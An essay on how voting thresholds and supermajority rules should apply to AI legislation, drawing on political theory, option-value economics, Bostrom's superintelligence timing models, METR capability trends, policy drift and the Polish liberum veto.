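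Some historical evidence supports this case. In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt point out that powerful groups often write limits on majorities as insurance before they give up power. Chile's outgoing dictatorship reserved nine Senate seats for people it appointed. In the first election after the transition, the centre-left won 55% of the vote and 22 of the 39 elected seats, but the appointed senators gave the dictator's conservative allies a majority. Levitsky and Ziblatt would not let a majority override basic liberties or the democratic process, but would let it decide ordinary legislation. They repeat in *Guarding Against Minority Rule* (2026) that they do not favour unlimited majority rule. On their test, a law that let the government use AI to silence its opponents should face a high barrier, while a law that required safety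 testing should not.

Przeworski's claim about property, however, holds only where the default favours owners. The default often does, because owners can usually go on using what they have until a law stops them, but a quota does not guarantee this. If a strict AI law is already in force, developers need 67 votes to repeal it, and the two-thirds quota protects the people who wanted them restrained.

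### Schwartzberg's alternative

Schwartzberg objects to supermajority rules even when they do little practical harm. In her view, a democracy should presume that its citizens' judgments have equal merit. When 60 members vote one way and 40 the other, and the 40 win, everyone can see from the count that the rule gave more weight to the smaller group. She calls a group that wins this way an "enumerated minority".

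Melissa Schwartzberg does not want a bare majority to change fundamental laws overnight. In CMC Forum's *Counting the Many Interview with Melissa Schwartzberg*, she describes "complex majoritarianism", in which a change might need a waiting period, several majority votes in succession, or different kinds of majority, such as of the population and of states. When a vulnerable group has a specific interest to protect, such as an indigenous people's water rights, she recommends a targeted veto, like the one over the archive of recordings.

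The legal scholar Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*, thinks that requiring two majority votes some time apart for a constitutional change brings back the bias Schwartzberg set out to remove. The default wins whenever the majority changes its mind between the votes. If a proposed change has a 70% chance of winning each vote, and the two results are independent, requiring the second vote lowers its chance of passing from 70% to 49%.

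Posner is right that the bias returns, though in a different form. A steady majority of 55 members will eventually overturn the default under Schwartzberg's scheme, but might never do so under a 60% rule. The scheme is a real improvement for most constitutional questions, but it may be a small one for AI, because a year's delay gives developers another year under the old rules.

His criticism applies more strongly to her idea of combining different kinds of majority, which can work like a high quota, as Przeworski's calculation for two chambers shows. Vermeule likes such indirect checks because they slow change without making it explicit that the larger side has lost to the smaller. Przeworski dislikes them for nearly the same reason, since voters cannot easily see how much support a bill really needs. Someone who cares most about equal respect may side with Vermeule, while someone who cares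 most about who benefits will probably side with Przeworski.

Posner also observes that clubs, companies and charities nearly all use supermajority rules, although people join them voluntarily. He argues that they do so for stability and to stop temporary majorities from taking what belongs to others. This counts against the idea that such rules are an insult, since people seem willing to accept them from their equals. But a claimant who dislikes how a state's AI system decides benefits has nowhere else to apply, whereas a member who dislikes a club's default can usually leave.

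### Where McGann's argument weakens

McGann's case for simple majority depends on coalitions that shift. A group outside the winning coalition can offer a member of that coalition support on many issues in exchange for the one thing the group cannot do without. The winners know this, so they have a reason to treat outsiders decently. James Madison, a framer of the US Constitution, argued similarly in 1787 that a large republic would contain too many interests for one majority to hold together.

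This fails for a persistent minority. If the two large groups on the eight-member committee always vote together out of loyalty, they have six votes. The workers' pair then has no influence with a quota of 5 or 6, and only a quota of 7 gives it any power. Proposition 1 is still formally true, because it assumes that members vote sincerely for whatever they prefer, and so it counts coalitions that *could* form on those preferences even if they never do. McGann's assumption seems reasonable for truck drivers, whom either party might want to win over, but not for a small people whose neighbours have outvoted them for decades.

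The argument is also weak, secondly, for decisions that nobody can reverse, such as the release of the archive model. McGann argues that majority rule protects minorities because they can overturn decisions that hurt them, but a low quota doesn't help them overturn a decision that is irreversible.

Qvortrup and Trueblood (2023), in *The case for supermajority requirements in referendums*, argue that binding constitutional referendums justify higher thresholds because their results tend to last and leave the losers no room for compromise, whereas the next election can reverse ordinary policy. To Schwartzberg's complaint that any particular threshold is arbitrary, they reply that the right one can depend on the context. They also deny that such requirements paralyse a country. In Switzerland, which requires a majority of voters and a majority of cantons for some proposals, 228 of 413 referendums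 between 1866 and 2015 ended in defeat, but only nine failed because of the double requirement. The count of nine may understate the requirement's effect because, as Schwartzberg says of legislatures, proposals that cannot meet a high threshold often never reach a vote.

Their argument supports a high threshold for a bill to publish the indigenous archive as an AI model, because passing that bill would do the permanent harm. It does not support a high threshold for a bill to stop a company from publishing the same model, because there the permanent harm comes from failing to act, and each extra vote required makes that harm more likely. Irreversibility therefore weakens McGann's argument in the first case and strengthens his conclusion in the second.

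McGann thinks that a minority can get its way on an issue vital to it by trading votes on other matters, if the majority cares little about that issue. The ten representatives might save the recordings by supporting a budget that divides the other ninety. But he admits that if both sides see the issue as vital, there is probably no solution that satisfies them both. The pace of AI development may be such an issue, because some people fear a catastrophe if development continues and others fear Chinese dominance if it slows, and neither group is likely to trade its vote for a better budget.

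## The case for setting the threshold by which mistake is worse

As the two archive bills show, the same high quota can prevent permanent harm or allow it. On a third view of thresholds, the option that would do more damage if it turned out to be wrong should need the extra votes, whether that option is to act or not to act.

### A formula for the quota

Suppose a share *s* of *n* voters support a measure. Each opponent loses *a* if it passes, and each supporter loses *b* if it fails. Passing it costs the opponents (1−*s*)*na* in total, and rejecting it costs the supporters *snb*. The measure should pass when rejecting it would cost more:

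*sb* > (1−*s*)*a*, so *s*(*a*+*b*) > *a* and *s* > *a*/(*a*+*b*).

| Losses | Share of support to exceed | Votes to pass, out of 100 | Votes to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters lose four times as much (*b* = 4*a*) | 20% | 21 | 80 |
| Equal (*a* = *b*) | 50% | 51 | 50 |
| Opponents lose twice as much (*a* = 2*b*) | Two thirds | 67 | 34 |
| Opponents lose four times as much (*a* = 4*b*) | 80% | 81 | 20 |

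In the first row, 21 members can pass a bill that 79 oppose. Stopping it takes 80 votes, so the rule requires a supermajority for inaction.

The formula adds up gains and losses across people, which not everyone thinks a constitution should do. For those who accept this, *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (Azrieli, Jain and Kim, 2025) sets out a stronger result. If all voters have the same chances of gaining and losing, no voting procedure produces more total welfare on average than a quota set this way. Asking people how strongly they feel doesn't help, because they can exaggerate.

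Simple majority follows when the two losses are equal. In a well-known defence of majority rule, *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, Rae (1969) imagined a committee member who wants to avoid having the committee reject a proposal the member likes or impose one the member dislikes. Rae treated these outcomes as equally bad, and explained in a footnote that he had set aside differences in intensity because the problem was intractable.

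On a committee of five whose members are each as likely to vote yes as no, a member gets their way about 69% of the time with a quota of three, 63% with a quota of four and 53% with a quota of five. But Rae also observed that a conservative would probably mind unwanted change more than unwanted stability. If a member minds unwanted change four times as much, quotas of four and five are equally good and both are better than three, which matches the 80% in the table.

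With a quota below one half, two contradictory measures could both pass. Rae's example of such a quota that works is the US Supreme Court's "rule of four", which lets four of the nine justices make the court hear a case. It works because agreeing to hear one case doesn't stop the court from hearing another. Vermeule notes that quotas below one half are rare.

The formula avoids the contradiction if an assembly also applies it to repeals. If 21 votes out of 100 are enough to pass a safety law, because wrongly rejecting it would do four times as much harm as wrongly passing it, then repealing the law takes more than 80. The protection depends on the harm, so it is the same whether the law is in force or only proposed.

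A single quota works less well when some voters predictably have more at stake than others. Azrieli and colleagues give an example with three voters. Two are each about equally likely to gain 10 or lose 100 from a proposal, while the third gains or loses only 1. The best quota is unanimity, because a lone objector has nearly a two-thirds chance of being a voter who would lose 100. The expected total gain is about 2.6 under unanimity, but would be about 5 if only the two high-stakes voters had to agree. This strengthens the case for narrow vetoes like the one over the archive.

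### When a mistake is permanent

An irreversible decision has an extra drawback, because people can't use what they learn later to change it. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced this idea to environmental economics. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the 1974 model, in which a planner can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent, but the planner will know more about its costs and benefits by the second period.

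The same reasoning applies to publishing an AI model's weights. Suppose publication would bring benefits worth 10 in each of two years, but the model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it will do damage worth 75 in the second year, whether the developer publishes it in the first year or the second. A year of testing would settle whether it is dangerous.

- Publishing now is worth 10 + 10 − (0.2 × 75) = 5.
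- Never publishing is worth 0.
- Testing for a year, then publishing only if the model is safe, is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

Publishing now is better than never publishing, but waiting is better still, and the value of waiting is the difference between 8 and 5. This kind of value comes from learning something in time to act on it, and Fisher shows that it does not depend on a dislike of risk.

If the tests would reveal nothing, publishing in the second year would be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the developer would never publish and waiting would be worth 0. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, also explains that delaying has no benefit if it cannot reduce the uncertainty.

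Delay can also do permanent damage. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where acting early may waste money that can't be recovered, but waiting allows irreversible warming. In the AI example, publishing now would again be best if a year's delay did permanent harm worth more than 3, perhaps to patients the model would have helped.

The value of waiting can also be modest. The chapter describes research on forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of value, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. To use the formula, an assembly would add the value of waiting to the loss from the irreversible option. If *a* and *b* were otherwise equal, and failing to restrict a model also destroyed an option worth half of *b*, the quota for the restriction would fall from 50% to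 40%.

### Does a pause keep more options open?

Pausing AI development seems to preserve more choices than continuing it, since a government can lift a pause but nobody can undo a catastrophe. However, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists several ways a pause could also close off options. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks.

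Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that progress would be sudden and more dangerous when the pause ended. Society would also have had less practice with weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause would last until people could run dangerous models on ordinary consumer hardware, where no government could control them. Development might also move into military programmes or to less cooperative countries, and a short moratorium might become a permanent ban.

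Bostrom calls these outcomes plausible but doesn't estimate how likely they are. The last one depends partly on voting rules. If lifting a pause takes two thirds of the 100-seat assembly, 34 members can keep it in force indefinitely. If the pause instead expires after a year unless the assembly renews it, its supporters need enough votes to extend it. A pause therefore keeps options open only if ending it remains possible in practice.

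Bostrom thinks a pause would do the most good once developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then test that system directly. He advises moving quickly until that point and being ready to slow down there. Developers would have to pause just when release would be most profitable. Bostrom acknowledges that competition leaves a leading developer less room to pause on its own, since its lead may be only a few months.

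### Proposals that put the burden on going ahead

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold: a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and strong support from the public (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed it, says it is not a ban in the usual sense, since it simply requires adequate safety measures.

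The Statement gives no number for either condition. If "broad consensus" meant nine in ten of the relevant scientists, a little over a tenth of them could keep the prohibition in place. Under the formula, a 90% quota is right if building superintelligence too early would harm each opponent nine times as much as waiting would harm each supporter. Anyone who takes the risk of extinction seriously will think nine is far too low.

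The Statement would make a prohibition hard to lift, but existing supermajority rules can make it just as hard to impose. In a US poll that the institute released with the Statement, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current, unregulated approach. If an assembly divided the same way, a prohibition would pass under a 60% threshold but fail under a two-thirds threshold.

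Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applies a similar asymmetry to the goals of a superintelligence. He proposes an AI that would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, wherever those wishes agree. He calls strong agreement of this kind coherence, and writes that "it should be easier to counter coherence than to create coherence." The AI should look carefully for objections, and should need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards one particular future.

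Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference held by 60%. If the 10% are objectors, the 60% are supporters and the rest are indifferent, the formula gives the same result when each objector stands to lose more than six times as much as each supporter.

He also asks us to suppose that our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. That may be a poor reason for the AI to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

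Later in the same essay, however, Yudkowsky worries that these rules would make it too hard to move away from the programmers' initial design, because any decision to drop the rules would itself have to be a compromise. He therefore treats them as a possible feature of a good future, and would include them in the AI's starting design only if they did not make that design too hard to change. Critics of supermajority rules make much the same complaint, but the default in this case is whatever a few programmers happened to choose.

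### The cost of delay

Bostrom's main argument against a long wait is that about 170,000 people already die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. He compares building it to surgery that may kill the patient but treats a heart condition that is otherwise fatal.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If the launch succeeds, everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of failure, launching increases life expectancy when

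(1−*x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97%.

If success would extend the remaining 40 years to only 60, the acceptable risk falls to 33%.

The 97% figure applies only if the choice is now or never. When waiting makes the technology safer, the acceptable risk in Bostrom's model is much lower. During each year of delay, about 2.5% of people die before they can benefit, but researchers have time to reduce the risk of catastrophe. If that risk falls by a fifth each year, the best time to launch under his formula is when it reaches about 10%. This takes roughly seven years if the risk starts at 50% and three years if it starts at 20%. If it starts at 5%, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately.

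In a more elaborate version, developers test the system repeatedly and launch sooner if it keeps passing. The best plan is then a rule for responding to evidence instead of a fixed date, which fits Arrow and Fisher's reasoning. The rule works only if the people in charge would delay the launch after a failed test.

These results count only the interests of people alive today, and Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Leaving out future generations matters a great deal, because extinction would prevent every later life, whereas a ten-year delay would not. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. A few percent is still a big risk, but it is much smaller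 than some of the risks that are acceptable in Bostrom's models.

Delay also harms some people more than others. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Young, well-off people can more easily wait for the sake of caution. A legislature of healthy, prosperous people might therefore underestimate how much a delay harms others.

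### Who decides how large the losses are?

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. Yet by Bostrom's reasoning, someone of 58 usually has more to gain from an early launch than someone of 20. Both men care whether people now alive will survive, but they disagree about what AI is likely to do to those people.

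The main objection to the formula is that people who disagree about AI will also disagree about *a* and *b*, so the assembly would just argue about the quota instead of the bill. Suppose 55 of 100 members support a bill to pause development. Those who fear a catastrophe say that *b* is four times *a*, so the bill would need only 21 votes and pass. Those who expect medical breakthroughs say that *a* is four times *b*, so it would need 81 and fail.

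A deeper problem is that the formula assumes supporters lose if the bill fails and opponents lose if it passes. But a catastrophe would kill the opponents of a pause along with its supporters, so their votes reflect different beliefs about a danger they share. The formula can still help if *s* stands for the probability that the pause is necessary. If failing to pause when necessary would do four times as much damage as pausing needlessly, the assembly should act when that probability exceeds 20%. However, support from 30% of legislators doesn't show that the probability is 30%, because they may all have relied on the same mistaken report.

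Defenders of the formula can reply that every quota implies a judgment about the losses. A 60% rule is right only if opponents lose one and a half times as much as supporters, and simple majority is right only if they lose the same. An assembly that refuses to estimate *a* and *b* keeps the estimate implied by its existing quota, which most legislatures have never discussed. I think this reply refutes the claim that a uniform 60% rule is neutral, but it doesn't show which estimate an assembly should adopt.

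Rough agreement may also be enough. If some members think *b* is twice *a* and others think it is four times *a*, their quotas are 33% and 20%, and a bill with 40% support passes under both. The disagreement affects the result only when support falls between the two quotas. But if one side's quota is 20% and the other's is 80%, support for most contested bills falls in that range.

Another reply is to design votes that reveal how much people have at stake. *Semi-Flexible Majority Rules for Public Good Provision*, by Gersbach and Tejada, proposes several rounds of voting in which the threshold changes with the proposal. The votes then reveal how much people value a public good, such as a park. This could help when only the people affected know how much they have at stake, as with truck drivers facing automation. It would do less to settle a dispute about extinction, because knowing how much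 people fear it doesn't show whether the fear is justified.

*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (Manski 2024) offers a way to choose a quota when nobody knows the size of the gains and losses. Suppose welfare runs from 0 to 1 and everyone is at 0.7 under the status quo. A vote shows who expects to gain from a change but not how much. Each supporter could gain at most 0.3, and each opponent could lose at most 0.7. Manski's rule picks the option whose worst possible mistake is smaller. Putting *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.3 into the formula gives a quota of 70%. If everyone were doing badly, at 0.2, the quota would be only 20%.

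In general, the quota equals average welfare under the status quo, so the more a society has to lose, the more support a change needs. Manski knows of no voting procedure that works this way. Under his rule, the assembly doesn't have to argue about how good or bad the proposal would be, but it does have to know how well people are doing without it. An assembly can reasonably be expected to know this when it votes on a parking rule. But when the alternative to a bill is continued AI development, much of what people would gain or lose under the status quo has not happened yet.

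## What the status quo is when the technology keeps changing

An AI law may have quite different effects next year even if nobody amends it. This is a problem for every position on thresholds, because they all assume that voters know what the default is.

### From the text of a law to its effects

McGann, who argues that simple majority protects minorities best, traces the steps by which a law comes to affect people. Officials and courts interpret the text, and their interpretation becomes the government's policy. The policy's effects depend on technology and social customs, and how much people gain or lose from those effects depends on what they want. Requiring a supermajority makes the text hard to change, but its interpretation, its effects and what people want can all change without a vote.

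Suppose a state requires an official to review every decision by the AI system that handles its disability claims. At first the system makes 50 decisions a day for each official, which allows about eight minutes per decision in a seven-hour day. A faster system then makes 5,000 a day for each official, which allows five seconds, and the agency decides that clicking "approve" still counts as a review. Requiring a two-thirds vote to amend the law would help preserve its wording, but claimants have already lost most of the protection it once gave them.

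McGann's examples include privacy laws, which have a different effect now that computers are efficient. The effect of having no law can change too. Having no rules on trade unions hardly mattered in a farming society, but it mattered a great deal once many people worked in factories. Similarly, having no law on AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) mattered little when none of them worked well.

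McGann concludes that people must be able to say what the status quo is before they can favour it over an option most people prefer, and that nobody can say what it is over the life of a constitution. A defender of supermajority rules might reply that legislators only have to look a few years ahead. That is a good reply on most subjects, but AI can change a lot in that time.

Even a narrow veto can protect less as technology changes. The ten representatives of the indigenous people might hold a veto over any use of the archive of recordings. If later AI models could imitate the ceremonies from a few clips visitors had posted online, a company would no longer need the archive, and the veto would protect much less.

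### Drift and the people who want it

The political scientist Jacob Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, uses the term "drift" for a change in what a law does in practice while its text stays the same. For example, if prices rise by 3% a year, a minimum wage fixed in dollars loses about a quarter of its purchasing power in ten years.

Hacker's main point is that drift is often deliberate. Repealing a popular programme is difficult and conspicuous, so its opponents may instead block every attempt to update it and let changing circumstances weaken it.

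One of his cases is a law on workplace benefits, especially pensions, that the US Congress passed in 1974. A clause that almost nobody noticed exempted health plans from state regulation if the employer paid for them directly. At the time, independent insurers ran most health plans and spread the cost of illness across many firms. Companies rushed to set up their own plans so they could escape regulation and share fewer risks with other firms. The exemption increasingly frustrated states' efforts to help the growing number of people without insurance. To keep it, employers only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which they did fairly easily because they had strong lobbyists and the subject was complicated.

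An AI law could drift in the same way if it exempted models that companies use only internally. The exemption would seem minor as long as companies sold their best models to the public. If they began keeping those models for themselves, the exemption would cover the systems that mattered most, and the companies would need only a blocking minority to preserve it.

Drift isn't always someone's fault. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, point out that legislators may have other priorities or too few votes. Drift can also expand a programme, as it did with American disability insurance. In either case, they write, official inaction "does not preserve the status quo".

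They also find that people who lose from drift look for other places to act when their opponents block the obvious one, which may help explain why American states have passed their own AI laws. Congress eventually passed a major reform in two of their four main cases, health care and welfare, but not in labour law or disability insurance.

### When each quota acts

Suppose the 100 members of the assembly each want a different level of restraint on AI, from 1 (least) to 100 (most). The present law's actual effect is 50, and it falls by one point a month as AI systems improve. Someone can always propose an amendment to raise it by one point, and everyone who wants more restraint than the law now provides will vote for it.

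When the effect is *x*, 100 − *x* members want more restraint. If the quota is *q*, the amendment passes when

100 − *x* ≥ *q*, so *x* ≤ 100 − *q*.

| Quota | An increase passes once the effect falls to | Months until then | If the effect rises instead, a reduction passes once it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 49 | 1 | 52 |
| 60 | 40 | 10 | 61 |
| 67 | 33 | 17 | 68 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 101 |

With a simple majority, the assembly acts almost at once. With a quota of 60, no proposal can pass while the effect falls from 49 to 41, even though most members want more restraint. The amendment that finally passes raises the effect only to 41, and a month later the effect is back at 40. The assembly can hold it there but cannot restore it to 50, because only 55 members would prefer 50 to 40. Under unanimity, the member who wants the least restraint can block every increase until the law has no effect.

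A large increase is harder to pass than a small one. With a quota of 60, an amendment that would take the effect straight back to 50 fails until the effect has fallen to 31. Before then, too many members near the middle prefer the existing law, which they find slightly too weak, to one they would find much too strict.

Drift can also make a law stricter. Suppose a law covers every AI model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. As computing gets cheaper, university laboratories and small firms cross the threshold, and the law restricts people the legislators meant to leave alone. If the effect rises from 50, a simple majority relaxes the law at 52, but a quota of 60 delays this until 61. The high quota now helps the members who want more restraint, and developers complain about gridlock. The same law could drift the other way if better training methods let developers build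 dangerous models with less computing power. Legislators who adopt a quota may therefore not know whom it will favour.

Drift also causes trouble for Manski's rule, which sets the quota equal to average welfare under the status quo. If welfare falls from 0.7 to 0.4 as a law decays, the quota should fall from 70% to 40%. The assembly would have to keep measuring welfare and changing its own voting rule.

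A high quota also gives more power to whoever interprets the law. Suppose a regulator can choose how strictly to apply it. With a simple majority, the assembly will correct any level of restraint other than 50 or 51. With a quota of 60, it will leave any level from 41 to 60 in place, and with a quota of 67, any level from 34 to 67. McGann calls this power a possible form of "concealed guardianship" if the interpreters are unelected.

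Legislators can limit drift by writing automatic updates into a law, as when a minimum wage rises with prices. For AI, they would need some equivalent of a price index.

### The pace of AI and the pace of legislation

The closest thing to such an index may be the time horizon, a measure developed by the research group METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model should have a 50% chance of completing. Length here means how long a skilled person takes, and the model is usually several times faster. Most of the tasks involve software, so a model with a two-hour horizon may still fail at other kinds of two-hour work.

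METR's original data showed the horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

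A US Congress lasts two years, and a bill that hasn't passed by then must start again. At the current pace, the horizon would double 6.7 times in those two years, growing about a hundredfold. Even at the older pace it would grow elevenfold. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years, from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared about halfway through, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to a draft that had none.

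The AI Act was slow to pass even though no single country had a veto over it, so abolishing vetoes does not by itself make legislation fast. Suppose a simple majority in the 100-seat assembly takes nine months to pass each bill. By the time the first bill passes, the effect has fallen from 49 to 40, the same as under a 60% rule that acts at once.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, though the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

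Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real work is much messier than METR's tasks. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, estimates in the style of METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizons OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would matter less to legislators, because it amounts to about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If he is right, laws that depend on what AI can do in real workplaces will drift more slowly than METR's figures suggest.

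A hundredfold increase in the time horizon of AI systems would weaken some laws more than others. A law that forbids an AI system to make the final decision on a benefit claim applies just as well to a better system, but a law that names the tests a model must pass can go out of date quickly. By May 2026, METR was warning that its own set of tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. If a statute had required developers to use those tasks, the legislature would have needed to amend it.

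### What happens if no AI law passes

People often describe the default for AI as "development continues". This is broadly right, but development continues under older laws and within practical limits.

New technology can make an unchanged law far more severe for a developer. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Congress had not passed a new law on AI and copyright, but the existing law sets damages for each work, so a company that copied books on this scale faced an enormous bill.

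People whom an AI system injures may also be able to sue under ordinary negligence law, which gives developers a reason to be careful. That incentive is weaker for very large harms. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion releases a model that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. The authors could at least be paid for their books, whereas no payment would make up for a catastrophe.

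Markets also restrain developers somewhat. Customers may abandon a company whose product is unreliable, though investors may also punish it for releasing the product after a rival does. Shortages of advanced chips and electricity slow development, but they affect careful and reckless developers alike. A new power station or a more efficient chip can ease these limits without a vote.

By default, development therefore continues as fast as money, chips and electricity allow, subject to laws that courts are still working out how to apply. A supermajority rule usually helps developers when a bill would restrict them, but it works against them when a bill would shield them from lawsuits or override state AI laws, because the default is then the stricter option.

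### Is the default neutral?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued for decades against treating existing arrangements as a neutral starting point. His best-known example is a period of American law named after *Lochner v. New York*, a 1905 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. Sunstein writes in *Reply* (2003) that until 1937, the Court thought governments had no power to require minimum wages or maximum hours.

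Sunstein traced these rulings to a mistaken baseline. In his account, the judges treated the common law, which covers matters such as property and contracts, as part of nature. They therefore saw a law against a baker agreeing to work 14 hours a day as an intrusion that needed a special excuse. But judges had made the common law too, and its rules gave employers much of their bargaining power. Big Think summarises the wider conclusion of his book *The Partial Constitution* as a denial that "status quo neutrality" exists.

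*Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (Bernstein 2003) disputes Sunstein's account of what the judges believed. Sunstein admitted that his original article "was not a work of legal history", but he thought Bernstein's picture was incomplete. This dispute matters little for voting rules, because the point about baselines can be correct even if the judges had other reasons.

Rae made a similar point about the property and contract rules that AI companies depend on. Another example is company law, which limits what a developer's shareholders can lose. This is partly why the developer in the liability example risks so much less than the damage it might cause.

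Sunstein's argument removes a presumption in favour of inaction, but it doesn't create one in favour of restraint. If the state helps to create the default, the default needs a defence like any other option, but that doesn't show which default would be better. A rule that banned AI development until a majority approved it would also be a political choice.

Someone can accept all this and still give inaction some preference because they think doing harm is worse than allowing it. The philosopher Philippa Foot described two rescues. In one, a driver hurrying to save five people has to leave another person to die elsewhere. In the other, the driver can reach the five only by running over someone trapped on the road. One person dies in each case, but most people think the driver may go on in the first and must stop in the second. On this view, a government that bans a useful medical AI system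 imposes a loss on patients, while one that doesn't stop a dangerous system only fails to protect people.

The formula *a*/(*a*+*b*) shows how large a preference this would justify. Someone who thinks harm the government does counts twice as much as equal harm it allows should want a two-thirds quota.

The distinction works best when nobody does the harm that the government allows, as with a flood, but with AI somebody often does. A developer that knowingly releases a dangerous model is more like the driver who runs a person over, and a government that stops the developer is not wronging an innocent bystander. Opponents of regulation can fairly answer that most developers hurt nobody and that a licensing law would burden them all. But then the preference for inaction depends on how likely AI models are to hurt people, which is usually what the legislators disagree about.

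Deliberate drift makes it even harder to say that a legislator has only allowed a harm. Suppose a legislator knows that officials now have five seconds to review each disability claim, and blocks an amendment because the faster system saves money. The claimants seem to have nearly as strong a complaint as if the legislator had openly voted to abolish the review, even though the legislator passed no law that took anything away from them.

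## The liberum veto in Poland-Lithuania

For more than a century, a single deputy could end a session of the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, and void everything the session had agreed. Critics of this *liberum veto* (roughly, "I freely forbid") say that it left the country defenceless. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the Commonwealth's land between them, and it ceased to exist in 1795. Calhoun, who wanted a veto for every major interest, thought Poland proved that a government with such a veto could last.

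### How one deputy could end a session

The Sejm consisted of the king, an appointed Senate and a chamber of deputies, whom the nobles, about a tenth of the population, chose in regional assemblies. A law needed the consent of all three parts, and the king gave his assent to all of a session's laws together at the end. A session that ended early therefore produced no laws. If the deputies had agreed on 20 bills and one deputy then broke up the session over the next, all 21 failed. Under an ordinary consensus rule, he would have stopped only the bill he disliked.

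*Between Liberty and Crisis* (Perłakowski 2021), a history of the Sejm from 1697 to 1763, distinguishes the right to object, which nobles valued as part of free speech, from the *liberum rumpo*, the right to break up a session. Perłakowski thinks the *liberum rumpo* was the real menace.

For a long time the Sejm worked by general agreement without giving any single deputy a veto. Lewandowska-Malec (2025), in *Uwagi na marginesie książki Michała Zbigniewa Dankowskiego Liberum veto*, a review of a book about the veto, explains that deputies argued until they agreed instead of voting, with their speaker mediating. They could leave a disputed matter for the next Sejm, or pass a law that applied only in the regions whose deputies accepted it. When deputies threatened to walk out, the others took little notice, even if a whole province was leaving. The great majority of sessions before 1652 ended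 successfully.

In 1652 a deputy, Władysław Siciński, refused to let a session of parliament run past its time limit, and it ended without passing any laws. The economic historian Mikołaj Malinowski connects the new practice of letting one deputy block a session with a quarrel over when to elect kings. Poland was facing a Cossack uprising and several foreign enemies, and the king's supporters wanted to elect each new king before the old one died. Their opponents, led by the magnates (the richest landowners), saw this as a threat to the nobles' liberties and insisted that one deputy could stop it. The quarrel led to civil war in the 1660s, which the king's side lost. The king abdicated in 1668, and the veto entered the fundamental laws in 1669.

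Defenders of the liberum veto made the same case that people now make for high voting thresholds. In 1660, while the royal court was preparing its reforms, Andrzej Maksymilian Fredro argued that the right to object let a minority defend the constitution against a reckless majority.

### How many sessions failed

Malinowski, citing Jędruch's guide to Polish parliaments, writes that 28 sessions ended early between 1697 and 1763. Perłakowski describes 22 sessions in the same years that ended in obstruction or failure and passed nothing. Nine were under Augustus II, who died in 1733, and 13 under his son, Augustus III.

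The gap probably comes from what each writer counts as a broken session. Augustus II called off a session in 1728 because he was ill, and he died during another in 1733. A session in 1701 stopped after three weeks and met again that winter. Adding these three gives 25. The session of 1718 is harder to classify. Perłakowski writes that Russia almost certainly had it broken up, but he also lists it among the successful sessions because the deputies postponed it and kept the laws they had already passed.

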